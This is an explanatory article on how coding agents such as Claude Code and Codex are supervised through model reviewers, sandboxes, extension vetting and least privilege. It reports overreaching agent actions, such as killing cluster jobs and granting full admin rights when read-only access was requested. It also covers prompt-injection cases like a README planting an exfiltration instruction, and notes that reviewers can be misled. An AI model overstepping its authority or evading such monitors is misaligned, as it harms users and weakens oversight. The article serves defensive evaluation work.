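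When the reviewer blocks a call, Claude gets a reason, usually the name of the rule the call broke, and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At first, unattended runs ended at this point because there was nobody to ask. In these runs, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets Claude continue, which is convenient for long jobs but gives a misbehaving agent more attempts.

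Most of the dependency update runs without interruption. By default, the reviewer allows Claude to install packages that the project lists, upload the new branch and open a pull request that matches the user's request. If the user has saved a narrow rule for `npm test`, the tests run without review unless a setting sends all shell commands to the reviewer. If the code host rejects the upload and Claude starts searching the machine for another token, the reviewer should block the search, because looking for usable credentials breaks one of its default rules.

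### What the reviewer gets to read

The reviewer gets the user's messages, most of Claude's tool calls and the project's CLAUDE.md file, but not Claude's explanations or the results of the tool calls.

Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations from the reviewer because Claude might argue persuasively for a bad action, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. It also withholds tool results because they can contain planted instructions. Suppose Claude reads a README with an instruction to send a file of passwords to a web address. The reviewer doesn't see the README, but it does see the command to send the file and the user's messages, none of which request it.

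Anthropic compared this arrangement with two others on a set of overeager actions. The reviewer performed worse when it also got the explanations and results. When it got only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The disadvantage is that the reviewer gets little information about the agent's surroundings. If Claude cancels a job on a computing cluster, the reviewer can't determine whether Claude found the job's number in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since added a few facts to the reviewer's input that the harness collects itself. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, for instance, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer.

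A separate check scans tool results before Claude reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like a planted instruction. An attacker therefore has to get past the scan, divert Claude from its task and produce a command that the reviewer accepts as part of the user's request.

### When a request counts as permission

Much of the reviewer's job is to decide what the user has agreed to. Anthropic sorts the reviewer's rules into four levels. Hard rules, such as the built-in one against sending out private data, apply whatever the user writes. Softer rules block destructive actions such as a force push, which overwrites the history on the code host. Exceptions allow some routine actions that the softer rules would otherwise block. An explicit request from the user can also override the softer rules. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, but "clean up the repo"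 doesn't.

Users can also tighten the limits in conversation. If they tell Claude to wait for a review before deploying, the second model blocks deployments that it might otherwise allow. However, Claude Code condenses old messages in long sessions and may lose the instruction, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

By default, the reviewer trusts only the workspace and the remote repositories already connected to it. Companies can describe their own systems in plain sentences so that the reviewer doesn't treat an internal server as an outside destination. A developer's personal exceptions can override a company's softer rules, so these rules are a poor way to enforce policy.

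### Codex's Auto-review

Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that acts only when Codex needs approval, for example to run a command outside the sandbox, make a blocked network connection, edit files outside the permitted folders or call a connected tool.

The reviewer is a second Codex agent with a narrower job. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), one reason for separating the two is that OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, so that agent may come to treat an approval request as another obstacle.

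| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, web requests and outside tools that no rule covers | Actions that need approval, mainly to cross the sandbox boundary |
| Information for the reviewer | User's messages, tool calls, project instructions | User's messages, tool calls and their results, Codex's visible messages |
| Own investigation | None | Occasional read-only checks |
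| Repeated blocks | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, the user decides | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the turn |

OpenAI lets Codex's reviewer see tool results, while Anthropic withholds them from Claude Code's reviewer. With those results, Codex's reviewer may be able to find out who owns a branch before it allows a deletion, but it can also be exposed to text planted by an attacker. Neither reviewer sees the main model's private reasoning.

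Trębacz and colleagues use a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use to illustrate how Auto-review works. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. With manual approval, the other 720 would each have prompted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. After 4 of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user.

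The snapshot doesn't show whether the 7 denied actions or any of the 713 approved ones were dangerous. Auto-review depends heavily on the sandbox, which handled 93% of the actions in the snapshot. Codex can delete uncommitted work inside the workspace, for example, without review. OpenAI advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox or add narrow rules first.

### False alarms and misses

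Two figures describe a reviewer's accuracy. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. In March 2026, Anthropic published both for auto mode:

| Test set | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | 8.5% false positives | 0.4% false positives |
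| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% false negatives | 17% false negatives |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% false negatives | 5.7% false negatives |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

The 17% is probably the most important of these figures for everyday use, but it's also the least certain. It represents about 9 of the 52 actions, and with such a small sample the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

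In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. In one example, the user asked Claude to clean up a pull request, and the reviewer took this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change outweighed its benefits.

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 tool calls are dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the reviewer blocks about 8 and misses 2. It also blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless calls (0.4%), so only about one block in six is justified. The second stage is still worth having, because the first stage alone would produce about 850 false alarms for 9 justified blocks.

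A false alarm usually does little harm, because Claude tries another approach. But false alarms make the number of blocks a poor measure of how much harm the reviewer prevents. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode works. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto could therefore see the same figure even if its agents never attempted anything dangerous.

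OpenAI has published better figures than Anthropic, but from different tests. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests in a sample from March 2026. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack. The prompt-injection figure fell to 90.2% when they included destructive deletions and data tampering, though they considered many of the additional misses too minor to block. Synthetic cases may be easier to recognise than Anthropic's 52 real ones, so these figures don't show that Auto-review is the better reviewer.

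Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving commands. They don't consider Auto-review a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### The case for making auto mode the default

Anthropic published more evidence in August 2026, when it announced the new default. In the study of 1,053 testers described in the previous section, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode's block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

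Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. It missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers refused only 6 of those, or about 5%. If users at work behave similarly, asking them to approve whatever auto mode allows would add many prompts and very little safety. But the commands in this test were clearly dangerous, which should make them relatively easy for a model to catch.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only those from customers who allow such use of their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, Claude did something the user had not explicitly requested that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. In flagged auto mode sessions, the figure was 2.4%.

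This is closer to ordinary work than the tester study, but weaker evidence about cause and effect. Users chose their own modes, so those who approved actions manually may have had riskier tasks. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so auto mode's percentage would be lower if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even if it prevented no additional harm.

Anthropic's examples of what auto mode has stopped inside the company include two attempts that a careful colleague would have objected to but might not have seen. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs) and delete hundreds of GPUs' worth of training jobs that were still running. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

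The AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The new reviewer caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including the shared ones, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

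The result on the unseen attacks suggests that the improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared. It also supports the idea that missing information causes some of the reviewer's errors. Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses, so the 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

### No successful attacks in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test for prompt injection. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud. Trajectory Labs had developed the scenarios against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not share them with Anthropic.

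| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even in bypass mode, which has no reviewer. The reviewer in auto mode therefore had almost nothing left to catch, so Claude's impressive result is little evidence of how well the reviewer works.

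In Codex, the success rate was about 70% lower with Auto-review than with full access. Some of this difference may come from the sandbox, which full access turns off.

Anthropic commissioned the comparison, which is one of several limits. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out any protections in the makers' browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. On the other hand, the OpenAI model ran at its highest reasoning setting, and the attacks were developed against an older Claude model, which should, if anything, have made them more effective against Claude than against Codex.

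Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level, if the attempts were independent. At that rate, an attacker would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. But the attempts weren't really independent, because each scenario ran ten times. If each of the 72 scenarios counts as one attempt, the upper limit rises to about 4%.

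Even these limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. A determined attacker can study the product and use each attempt to improve the next. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that in August 2026 a researcher's targeted attack on auto mode succeeded in most of a small number of trials, and that Anthropic reportedly described auto mode as a convenience feature, not a security guarantee.

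Willison prefers auto mode to constant requests for approval, but points out that it missed 11% of the testers' dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection, and had predicted that 2026 would bring a disaster in coding-agent security comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, though he hopes to be proved wrong. He wants a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm.

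Anthropic argues that an imperfect reviewer is still useful, because blocking most dangerous actions is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise use bypass mode. This is a good argument for turning auto mode on, but not for using it as a reason to give the agent more access.

### A harder test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests that left room for interpretation. They wrote 128 prompts about four kinds of maintenance: deleting old git branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. For example, a user might ask Claude to cancel an old job on a cluster where other people's jobs have similar names. The prompts varied in how precisely they described the action, how many targets they covered and whether they involved a test system or a more sensitive one.

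For each prompt, Ji and colleagues defined in advance which targets the user had authorised. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in isolated containers with imitation versions of the usual commands. Claude Opus then judged whether each change stayed within the authorised targets. A person independently checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

Claude attempted 253 changes, 142 of them unauthorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a false-negative rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised changes, or 19.8%.

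Part of the problem was that 93 of the changes were workspace edits, which skip the review. Of the 160 changes the reviewer did check, it allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 authorised ones (31.9%). Claude completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% in bypass mode.

These rates are far worse than Anthropic's 17%, but Ji and colleagues caution against a direct comparison. Anthropic used real overeager actions, while this test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. The setup also made workspace edits unusually dangerous. When Claude couldn't find the normal command for deleting stored files, it often edited a local file that listed them, and the test counted a removed entry as a deleted file. On many real systems, changing such a list wouldn't delete anything, though it could in a project whose configuration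 files control live infrastructure.

The 70.3% is harder to dismiss because it covers only changes that went through the reviewer. Deleting a colleague's branch can look as routine as deleting the user's own, and the reviewer doesn't see the tool results that might show who owns each branch. Extra caution didn't solve this. On the more sensitive systems, the overall false-negative rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

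Ji and colleagues ran each prompt only once, in April 2026. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer's model and given it more context, so the current version may do better. The experiment still shows a type of request that users should make more specific. If they name the exact job or branch, the reviewer can compare it with the command.

### Running the command before judging it

The command `npm test` doesn't show what the tests will do, which limits model reviewers as well as permission rules. Auto mode's reviewer receives Claude's tool calls, so it can take into account a script that Claude wrote earlier in the session. It doesn't receive the contents of a script that came with the repository.

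*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with CAPER, a research system that runs each shell command before deciding whether to keep the result. CAPER first saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works. It then runs the command with the network turned off, without yet giving the agent the output, and records which files the command changes, which passwords or keys it reads and which connections it attempts.

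CAPER condenses the record into a short report, typically under one kilobyte, and gives it to a model reviewer along with the user's request, the conversation and the command. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. If it refuses, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, the user asked for a database migration with the command `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because the user had requested it. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer refused the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

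Wu, Chen and colleagues used two sets of tasks. The first came from SABER, an existing benchmark in which an agent gets a development request that leads to harm if the agent isn't careful. They used the 682 tasks that need only the shell. In 275 of these, the danger comes from planted instructions. Another 174 test whether the agent makes mistakes on reasonable requests, and in the other 233 the user asks for something that the state of the project shows to be dangerous.

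The second set contains 102 tasks in which a project tool does what the user wants but also damages an unrelated file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command, so a reviewer that reads only that text can't tell the two apart.

| Approval system | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-damage tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
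| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER in a separate harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The agent in all four rows was the open model GLM-5.3-Flash, and both auto mode and CAPER used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer. Sharing the same models makes the two methods easier to compare, but the auto mode figures don't describe Claude Code with Anthropic's own models. Wu, Chen and colleagues corrected SABER's automatic scoring after finding false alarms. Under the original scoring, CAPER still had the lowest rate of harm, at 9.0% compared with 16.0% for auto mode.

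In a further experiment, the same reviewer saw the full conversation but no report of the command's effects. It allowed harm in 17.6% of the hidden-damage tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When a model predicted the effects from the available code, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins. When the reviewer was given the effects observed by running the command, it blocked only 1.0% of the twins and allowed harm in 7.8% of the hidden-damage tasks. Running the command mainly reduced how often the reviewer blocked harmless tasks for lack of information.

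Reviewing actions adds a noticeable but modest delay. A review took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and handling the snapshot added roughly 0.5 seconds for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. SABER tasks needed about ten reviews each, so the delay totals more than half a minute per task. Using the models cost an average of 1.9 cents per task, compared with 0.6 cents without any approval system.

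CAPER also interferes with some work. It blocked at least one command in 78.8% of SABER tasks, and the share of tasks the agent completed safely fell from 57.4% without approval to 48.6% with it. Since every SABER task contains a danger, these figures don't measure how often CAPER would interrupt an ordinary dependency update. The 1.0% for harmless twins is more encouraging, but it comes from small artificial projects.

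The method works only for effects that CAPER can contain and reverse. It can show that a test suite wipes a database stored in the container, then restore the data. If the tests use a production database on another server, turning off the network prevents the deletion, but the report shows only a failed connection. Uploading a branch has the same problem. Wu, Chen and colleagues suggest sending such traffic to a stand-in that records each request and returns a placeholder answer, though the real server may respond differently.

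A program may also behave differently the next time it runs. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows about CAPER and tries to get around it. CAPER reviews only shell commands and leaves file edits to the harness. The CAPER paper recommends using it with a sandbox and having a person review high-stakes actions.

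## How should new tools, plugins and connectors be admitted?

Permission rules and model reviewers check an agent's actions one at a time. By then, somebody has usually made the larger decision of what to connect to the agent. For the dependency update, the user might add a connector for the code host so the agent can read bug reports and open the pull request. Installing it takes a minute, and it usually stays connected for later tasks.

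### What an extension adds

Claude Code and Codex accept several kinds of extension:

- An MCP server offers tools to the agent. A local server runs on the user's computer. A hosted one, often called a connector, runs on another company's computers.
- A skill is a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts.
- A hook is a command that the harness runs at a set moment, such as the start of a session.
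- A plugin is a package that can install several of these at once.

An extension can add code that runs, text that the model reads and rights in an outside service.

| Extension | Code | Text for the model | Rights in outside services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local MCP server | Runs on the user's computer | Tool descriptions and results | Whatever its login allows |
| Hosted MCP server | Runs on the provider's computers | Tool descriptions and results | Whatever its login allows |
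| Skill | Its scripts, and any commands in its instructions | The instructions | None of its own, but its scripts may find saved logins |
| Hook | The command, every time the moment comes | Sometimes the command's output | None of its own, but the command may find saved logins |

A plugin can add everything in the table. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, offers a Codex plugin that installs skills and registers the company's MCP servers. One skill covers deploying programs and changing the records that direct visitors to a website. A developer who only wanted help with image uploads also gets that skill. In Claude Code, according to Soldani, a plugin can also add programs for the shell to use, start background processes and replace the main session's standing instructions as soon as the user enables it.

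Users can easily overlook the rights a new tool gives an agent, because they may not have to log in again. *MCP or CLI?*, from the error-tracking company Sentry, describes a local MCP server that reuses the login from Sentry's command-line program, so setting up both takes three commands. This is convenient, but the agent's new tools then use a login that the user created for their own work. Sentry doesn't consider the shared login a long-term solution, and acknowledges that a central login system would let organisations add their own requirements.

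The number of extensions also makes them hard to review. Willison's *Codex Tool Reference* (2026) lists the 232 tools, 89 of them for GitHub, and the 44 skills available in one Codex session on 31 August. The skills' main files alone contain about 615,000 characters, or roughly 100,000 words, which few users will read before they start work.

### Skills can run commands and grant permissions

Soldani points out that a skill in Claude Code can approve tool calls in advance, run shell commands as it loads, and register hooks that stay active for the rest of the session. People may miss this if they review a skill as if it were only a set of instructions.

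The `allowed-tools` field approves tools in advance but doesn't remove any others, which requires a different field. If it lists three tools for reading and searching files, Claude can use those three without asking until the user's next message. The skill may look read-only, but every other tool remains available under the usual rules.

Commands embedded in a skill's instructions run while Claude Code is preparing the text, before Claude reads it, so the model can't stop a malicious command even if it would have recognised it. Claude Code checks these commands against the permission rules, and outside auto mode it cancels the skill if a command isn't allowed. But a skill can use `allowed-tools` to approve its own command. The user's deny and ask rules override that approval, and a separate setting turns off embedded commands in most skills.

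Soldani advises reading every file in a third-party skill and looking for network calls, access to passwords and any instruction that discourages review. The skill's short description matters too, because Claude uses it to decide when to load the skill. If the description is too broad, Claude may load the skill, along with its advance approvals, for tasks the reviewer never considered.

### Sound code can return hostile data

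Anthropic separates two risks that people often treat as one: a tool's code might be malicious or faulty, and the data it returns might contain a prompt injection. For example, a GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still load a README that contains an injection.

Suppose the user carefully checks the code host's connector before the dependency update. The publisher is genuine and the code has no flaws. When the agent asks for the library's README, the connector returns the correct file, including the attacker's text. A malware scan of the connector couldn't have found that text because it is in the README, and the attacker may have added it after the scan.

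If a tool reads only a database that trusted employees maintain, its results are unlikely to contain planted instructions, but its code could still send copies of the records to somebody else.

A user judging a tool needs to know who wrote its code, what that code does, and who can write the text that the tool returns. Anyone with an account can write the text that a connector to a public bug tracker returns, even if a reputable company made the connector.

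Auto mode's scan of tool results addresses the second risk. Anthropic recommends that any harness check the results of tools that use the network as strictly as it checks web pages. A small, fast model can do this, though it adds some delay and will miss some attacks.

Some protections against bad actions also assume that the tool's developer is honest. According to OpenAI, Codex always asks before it calls a connected tool that is labelled as destructive, but the label comes from the tool itself. This helps when a careful developer has labelled the function that deletes a repository, but a malicious developer can leave the label out.

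### Local and hosted tools

A user can read the code of a local tool and pin it to an exact version, so that it stays the same until the user updates it. The operator of a hosted tool can change it at any time, and the user may not notice. Anthropic warns that a decision to trust a hosted tool at installation may therefore not apply later.

Local tools have this advantage only if the user pins them. If the command that starts a local server downloads the newest release each time, its developer can change the tool almost as easily as the operator of a hosted one. A local server may also pass requests to a hosted service, and pinning the server doesn't stop that service from changing.

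Hosted tools also have a safety advantage, because a hosted server gets only what the agent sends it and whatever its login allows it to reach. A malicious local server can read the user's files directly, since it normally runs with the user's full access. For a simple lookup service from a well-known company, this limit on access may matter more than being able to read the code. For a tool that handles customer records, a pinned local version inside a sandbox is usually the better choice, if someone has time to review it.

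### What signatures and reviews can establish

Companies often allow only tools from an approved registry, or only those with a valid signature. These checks are useful, but each verifies only something narrow about a tool.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who published the file, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the publisher is honest or careful |
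| Pinned version | That the code is the same as before | Whether that code was safe in the first place |
| Source review | What this version of the code does | What later versions will do, and what data the tool will return |
| Registry or directory listing | That the tool met the operator's requirements at the last check | What has changed since then |

None of these checks can detect an instruction that an attacker later adds to a README. Pinning also keeps known flaws in place until somebody reviews and installs the patched version.

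Users of hosted tools can't pin a version or verify a file, so they depend on continuing review. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its directory and advises users to treat any others as untrusted. Even good reviewers take some time to notice a change, and Anthropic gives no figures on how quickly its reviewers do so or how many bad connectors they catch.

Soldani recommends pinning a reviewed version of a skill and repeating the review after every update. He also warns that download counts, stars and official-sounding names don't show that anyone has reviewed the skill. His advice is sound, but following it is a lot of work for a team with dozens of extensions, which is a good reason to have fewer of them.

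A harness can also restrict what content can do if it may change after approval. Claude Code downloads the skills a user has enabled in their claude.ai account and checks for new versions about every ten minutes while the user works. In ordinary sessions on the user's computer, it doesn't run the commands embedded in these skills. A changed skill therefore can't run a command just by loading, though it can still mislead the model.

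### Configuration inside a repository

A repository can bring in extensions that a user didn't choose to install, because it can contain project settings, skills and hooks for everyone who works on the project. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* explains that a project's Codex settings can define an MCP server, including the command that starts it. This lets a team share its tools, but a stranger's repository can use the same feature. NVIDIA notes that a malicious hook in a repository can affect everyone who downloads that repository.

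Developers often download unfamiliar repositories just to read them or review a pull request. Claude Code therefore asks whether the user trusts a folder before it starts working there. The three flaws that outside researchers had reported by January 2026 all arose because Claude Code processed something from the folder before the user answered.

Since the fix, Claude Code waits for the answer. Anthropic now advises developers of similar products to treat opening a project and loading its settings like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's disk.

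The repair makes the question meaningful, but the user still has to answer it well. Someone who downloads a project to work on it has good reason to click yes, and probably hasn't read its settings. The folder also changes after the user accepts it, whenever they download a colleague's work. Soldani also found that a skill's advance approvals apply even in an unattended run in a folder the user has never accepted. Administrators can prevent this by allowing only centrally managed permission rules.

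GitLab reads the configuration file for its agents only from a project's default branch, so a change in a pull request has no effect until somebody merges it. This protection is only as good as the review before the merge. The review matters because the file can include a setup script, which GitLab says runs before the sandbox starts and can read the access token of whichever user started the job. Anyone who can change the file can therefore affect what runs with other people's access. GitLab recommends requiring a security reviewer's approval for every change to it.

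For the dependency update, the user should check for changes to agent settings, hooks and skills before opening a colleague's branch with an agent. The user can see these changes on the code host's website without running anything. The user should review them at least as carefully as changes to the program, because they may take effect before the agent does any work.

### Where should a tool run?

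Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists local MCP servers and hooks among the programs that run outside Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands. A user who turns on the sandbox may reasonably but wrongly assume that it covers them.

Developers can reuse Codex's sandbox for their own programs, and OpenAI gives an MCP server as an example. Suppose the agent in the dependency update has a local MCP server that searches a folder of saved release notes. Normally, the harness runs the server's start command directly. To confine the server, the developer changes this command so that it starts the sandbox, which then starts the server.

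The developer also needs a permission profile that specifies what the server can do. This server needs to read the folder of release notes and the system files that any program needs, and perhaps to write to a temporary folder. It doesn't need network access, because a local server can exchange messages with the harness through standard input and output. Under this profile, the operating system blocks the server if it tries to open the user's saved keys.

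The sandbox limits what the server's code can do but doesn't make the server's results trustworthy. If the saved release notes contain planted instructions, the server will still return them to the agent.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime can wrap a single MCP server in a similar way. By default, it blocks network access and almost all file writes. Anthropic warns that the runtime starts with these defaults if the settings file is missing, so a successful start doesn't prove that it loaded the user's settings. It's worth checking that the server can't read a file that should be off limits. The runtime should be installed in a folder that the server can't change.

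Secrets can reach a server through environment variables, which are settings that a program passes to other programs it starts. Codex's configuration lists the variables to forward to each server. Claude Code has an option that removes secrets from the variables it passes to hooks and local MCP servers, but it only removes those it recognises by name or format. Soldani notes that it leaves GitHub tokens in place, so a server that shouldn't have access to the code host could still receive one.

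Codex can also send an MCP server the sandbox's current limits (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI MCP Sandbox-State Metadata*). A database tool could then offer a more limited function in read-only mode instead of failing halfway through a change. But a malicious server can ignore this information, so sending it doesn't replace running the server in a sandbox.

Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs local MCP servers directly on the user's computer, as Claude Desktop does, because the virtual machine had caused problems with audits, updates and access to other programs.

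These are good reasons for not putting every server in one shared virtual machine, but weaker reasons for giving every server the user's full access. A server that searches a folder doesn't need to contact local databases, and a separate sandbox could limit it to that folder. But somebody has to write and maintain the limits for each server. Most Cowork users couldn't do that, so their administrators or the server's developer would have to.

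### An order for admitting a tool

The safest way to admit a tool is to enable only its read functions at first. Anthropic argues that companies can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. For the dependency update, the connector could at first read bug reports and existing pull requests while the user uploads the branch by hand. Read-only access prevents the tool from damaging the data it can read, but the agent may still leak that data by another route.

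The user should also try the tool on test data before giving it real data. Anthropic recommends this for any hosted tool outside its directory, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little harm. The user could create a repository with invented customer records and a fake password, then check where the agent and the tool send them. A test that finds no problem shows only how the tool behaved during the test, and the operator of a hosted tool can change it later.

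If the tool passes, the user can add functions that make changes, starting with narrow ones. A function that opens a pull request in one repository is easier to control than one that sends any request to the code host, because the user can write a permission rule for that specific action, an approval prompt can show what it will do, and a model reviewer can compare it with the user's request. The dependency update needs perhaps half a dozen of the 89 GitHub tools in Willison's list. General functions, such as one that runs any database query, should be added last, and many tasks won't need them.

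Before the tool gets real data, the user or an administrator should also limit its rights in the outside service. Limits in the harness may cover only one of several routes to that service. Sentry's MCP server and command-line program share a login, for example, so a rule that blocks one of the MCP tools doesn't stop the agent from using the command-line program. A login with fewer rights limits both. And if a connector's token doesn't permit merging, the code host will reject a merge even if a later version of the connector attempts one.

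## Can an agent's permissions be fitted to each task?

A sandbox profile or a connector's login usually stays the same from one task to the next. It has to grant enough access for the task that needs the most, which is far more than the agent needs to correct a spelling mistake.

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that every program and user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", which is their principle of least privilege. They also argued that access should start at nothing, so that somebody has to grant each right. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes both rules and points out that coding agents usually break them by inheriting the user's files, credentials and network access once installed.

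### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one user chose the billing file in that folder. The user didn't have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacked them.

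A coding agent with all of its user's rights is in the same position. An attacker who writes a README can't read the user's private repositories, but the agent can. If the agent follows an instruction planted in the README, it uses the user's rights on the attacker's behalf.

Limiting which tools the agent has doesn't solve this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits three toolkits for building agents, including LangChain and LlamaIndex. All three let developers control which tools a model gets, but the paper argues that by default they treat access to a tool as permission for every use of it. For example, giving an agent a payment tool doesn't mean agreeing to every payment it makes.

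### The smallest set of rights for the dependency update

For the dependency update, the smallest set of rights would look roughly like this:

| Stage | Rights the agent needs | When they end |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Read the source code, tests, dependency list and release notes | At the end of the task |
| Installation | Change the library's entry in the dependency list; download that release and the packages it requires | After installation |
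| Repair | Run the tests; edit the files involved in the failures | When the tests pass |
| Delivery | Upload one new branch to one repository; open one pull request | When the pull request is open |

The agent never needs to read saved keys, change git hooks or write to another branch. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) similarly says that permission to fix a failing test shouldn't include write access to the pipeline, the automated system that tests and releases the code.

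Nobody can complete the "Repair" row in advance, because the user learns which files need editing only after the new release has broken some tests. The release might also require a newer version of Node or a second library, and its notes might refer to a migration guide on another website. The agent gets stuck if its rights are too narrow, but rights that cover everything it might need are hardly narrower than before.

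Even for a fully known task, there may be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their online services. About 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud data, had several smallest sets, compared with 3.2% of Google tasks. The alternatives always allowed different operations, so someone has to choose between them. Official risk levels don't help much, because Microsoft gives the same level to one permission that reaches 11 endpoints (the addresses where programs send requests) and another that reaches 355.

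A developer can find unnecessary permissions for a recurring task by experiment. *Aletheia* (2026) checks the permissions that a repository's rules for coding agents request. It runs a task with all of them, then again with one removed, and flags that permission as unnecessary if the result still passes the tests. This could work for a weekly dependency update, though next week's release may break something different, and fixing it may require a permission that was flagged.

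### Policies that a model writes

Few users would write such a table for every task, so researchers have tried having a model do it. *AJAR* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these systems. In Progent, a model turns the user's request into a list of allowed tools and arguments, which ordinary software then enforces. The model revises the list as results come in, for example by restricting a tool to the file the agent has just found. Another system, AC4A, writes its policy once, before the agent starts.

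A policy fixed at the start is safe from instructions the agent reads later, but it can't account for what the agent discovers. Revising the policy solves that problem, but the results that prompt a revision may contain planted instructions.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes a stricter system that derives the permitted details of each call, such as the recipient and amount of a payment, from the user's request. The system asks the user about any call that doesn't match. If the request leaves a detail to be looked up, the agent does better to find it before submitting a precise task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that it can be unclear how to divide a request into precise permissions, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to requests for more than the user intended. Coding requests are often especially vague, such as "Fix the tests that break," which doesn't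 name any files.

### Rights that expire

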